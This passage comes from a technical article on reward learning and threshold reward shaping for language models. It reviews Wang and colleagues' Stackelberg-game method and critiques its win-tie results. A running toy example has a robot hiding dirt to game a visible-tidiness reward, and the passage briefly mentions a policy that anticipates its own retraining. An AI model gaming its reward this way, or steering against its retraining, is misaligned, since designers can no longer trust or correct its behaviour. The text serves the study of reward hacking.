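A *robust* method takes a set of rewards that the evidence allows and trains the policy to do well under the worst of them:

maximise over π the minimum over r in the set of J(π, r).

This protects the learner only if the set allows larger errors for some actions than for others. Laidlaw and colleagues note that some work assumes the learned reward is within a fixed distance d of the true one everywhere. For a single choice, the worst case then lowers every action's reward by d, which leaves the soft response unchanged. Their own objection to such sets is that real proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

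A set based on the data does better. The comparisons between cleaning and idling fix w at 1 but leave c undetermined. If c can lie between −2 and 2, the worst case for any policy that hides dirt is c = 2, which gives hiding a reward of −1. At temperature 1, the robot then cleans 62% of the time and hides the dirt 10% of the time, for a mean true value of 0.517. However, the robot would avoid any untested action just as strongly, including a better way of cleaning. Somebody also has to choose the range for c, because the data do not determine it.

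Regularising the reward means fitting it with an added penalty on its parameters, usually one that favours small values. With visible tidiness as the only feature, this acts like a higher temperature. Reducing w from the extreme fit of 5.74 to 1 would make the robot hide the dirt 46% of the time instead of 76%, but hiding would still be its most frequent choice. With the sensor included, the same penalty sets c to 0, since the comparisons contain no evidence about c. So when evidence about hidden dirt is missing, regularising produces a reward that ignores hidden dirt, which is the opposite of what the worst-case method does.

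A regulariser that depends on the learner's behaviour can cover behaviour that the comparisons leave out. REBEL, a method for robots, uses the learner's own return under the fitted reward as its regulariser. Its objective is therefore closer to a bilevel one than an objective with an ordinary penalty on parameters, and it needs trajectories from the learner while the reward is being fitted.

### Threshold rewards for language models

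Limiting how far a model can depart from its original behaviour can preserve habits that the user dislikes, so a designer may do better with a reward that exaggerates the user's preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) model the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. Inference-time alignment steers a language model's answers as the model generates them, without changing its weights.

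In one example, the original model gives a politically left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses those values as the rewards at temperature 1, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise that to 69%, and the user's mean value rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

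To find the best reward in general, let U(y) be the user's value for answer y and let the designer choose any reward r(y) between 0 and B. The model's response is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). The user's mean value is at least m exactly when

Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) (U(y) − m) ≥ 0.

Each term depends on only one answer, so the designer can maximise the sum one answer at a time. The term is largest at r(y) = B when U(y) is above m, and at r(y) = 0 when U(y) is below m. The highest achievable m is the one that makes this largest sum equal zero, and it is the user's mean value under the resulting policy. The best reward therefore gives B to every answer whose value is above this mean and 0 to every answer whose value is below it.

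Wang and colleagues derive the same form from the KKT conditions. The sum falls steadily as m rises, so they can find the threshold for each prompt by bisection. They estimate the sum from ten sampled answers or candidate tokens. With a large B, the hard threshold pulled the model too far from its original behaviour, so in practice they replace the jump with a smooth curve, Bσ(α(U(y) − m)), where σ is the logistic function and α sets its steepness.

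For the tidying robot with B = 2, temperature 1 and a uniform reference, the threshold reward is 2 for cleaning and 0 for both hiding and idling. The mean true value is 0.680, compared with 0.575 when the reward is the true value. But the threshold reward, like the reward fitted to the demonstrations, does not distinguish hiding from idling, so it suits only the situation for which the designer computed it.

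The derivation also assumes that the designer knows U. If the designer uses visible tidiness as U instead, the threshold is 0.872. Cleaning scores only 0.8, so it receives nothing, while hiding the dirt receives 2. The robot then hides the dirt 79% of the time, and the mean true value is −0.680, compared with −0.083 if visible tidiness were used directly as the reward. Threshold shaping therefore amplifies an error in the reward, even though it corrects a bias in the reference policy.

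### How well the threshold method performed

Wang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct on two datasets of human preferences, using a public reward model in place of the user. They applied the shaping to two ways of steering a model: ARGS, which scores candidate tokens with the reward model at each step, and controlled decoding, which uses a learned estimate of the final reward. The baselines were the unshaped reward and two simple rescalings, one using the minimum and maximum (Minmax) and the other using the mean and standard deviation (Meanstd).

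For each comparison, GPT-4 scored answers to 300 prompts in random order on qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. The *win-tie rate* is the share of prompts on which the new method's answer scored at least as well as the baseline's.

| Baseline | Average win-tie rate | Range over six settings |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped reward | 66.8% | 59.3% to 75.3% |
| Minmax | 69.6% | 59.3% to 76.0% |
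| Meanstd | 66.7% | 59.3% to 72.3% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because a tie counts as a full success. Two equally good methods that tied on a third of prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 67%. Without the number of ties, an average of 66% does not show that the new method is better. The six settings also leave out controlled decoding on Llama, where the unshaped method had failed to improve on the original model.

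Other results support the method more clearly. It had the highest average reward in every setting, although the reward model that guided the answers also scored them. Wang and colleagues therefore ran three further tests that used one reward model to guide answers and another to score them. The method again did best, beating the unshaped reward by 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06. Adding random noise to the reward hardly affected the method, but random noise is much easier to handle than a consistent error that favours one kind of answer.

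They also found evidence that the bound B on each token's reward helps. As they steered ARGS more strongly without the bound, the learned reward rose, but the win-tie rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40%. A tight bound prevented this at the strengths they tested. Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker, since it limits the KL divergence of an answer with T tokens only to TB/τ. With B = 12, τ = 1 and 128 tokens, that limit is 1,536, which would allow almost any answer.

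### Gaming as a follower's response

In game-theoretic terms, a robot that hides the dirt is a follower responding to a faulty commitment. Wang and colleagues compare the reward to a contract in which B limits the payment, and they cite Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who explain reward hacking in terms of incomplete contracts. On this view, the designer should change the terms, because a more capable follower will find the gap in them sooner.

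This helps when the designer knows the follower's options and what each is worth. The designer can then calculate that a penalty of more than 0.2 for hidden dirt makes an exact optimiser clean, or that exaggerated rewards will offset a biased reference policy. Standard Stackelberg models assume this knowledge, but in reward learning the designer often lacks it. The contract may have no term for lost belongings, the designer may misjudge the outcome from a photograph, or the follower may have an action that nobody listed. The game describes the consequences of each mistake but does not supply the missing information.

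How closely the learner matches the follower in the model also matters. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes correspondences that hold by definition, those that hold by theorem, and structural analogies that fail under identifiable conditions. The tidying problem is a Stackelberg game by definition, since it specifies the robot's actions and its response to every reward. A large language model is closer to an analogy, because its training only approximates a best response and nobody can list its actions. If the policy anticipates that its reward will be retrained, as in the analysis of alignment collapse, even the assumption that the designer moves first may fail.
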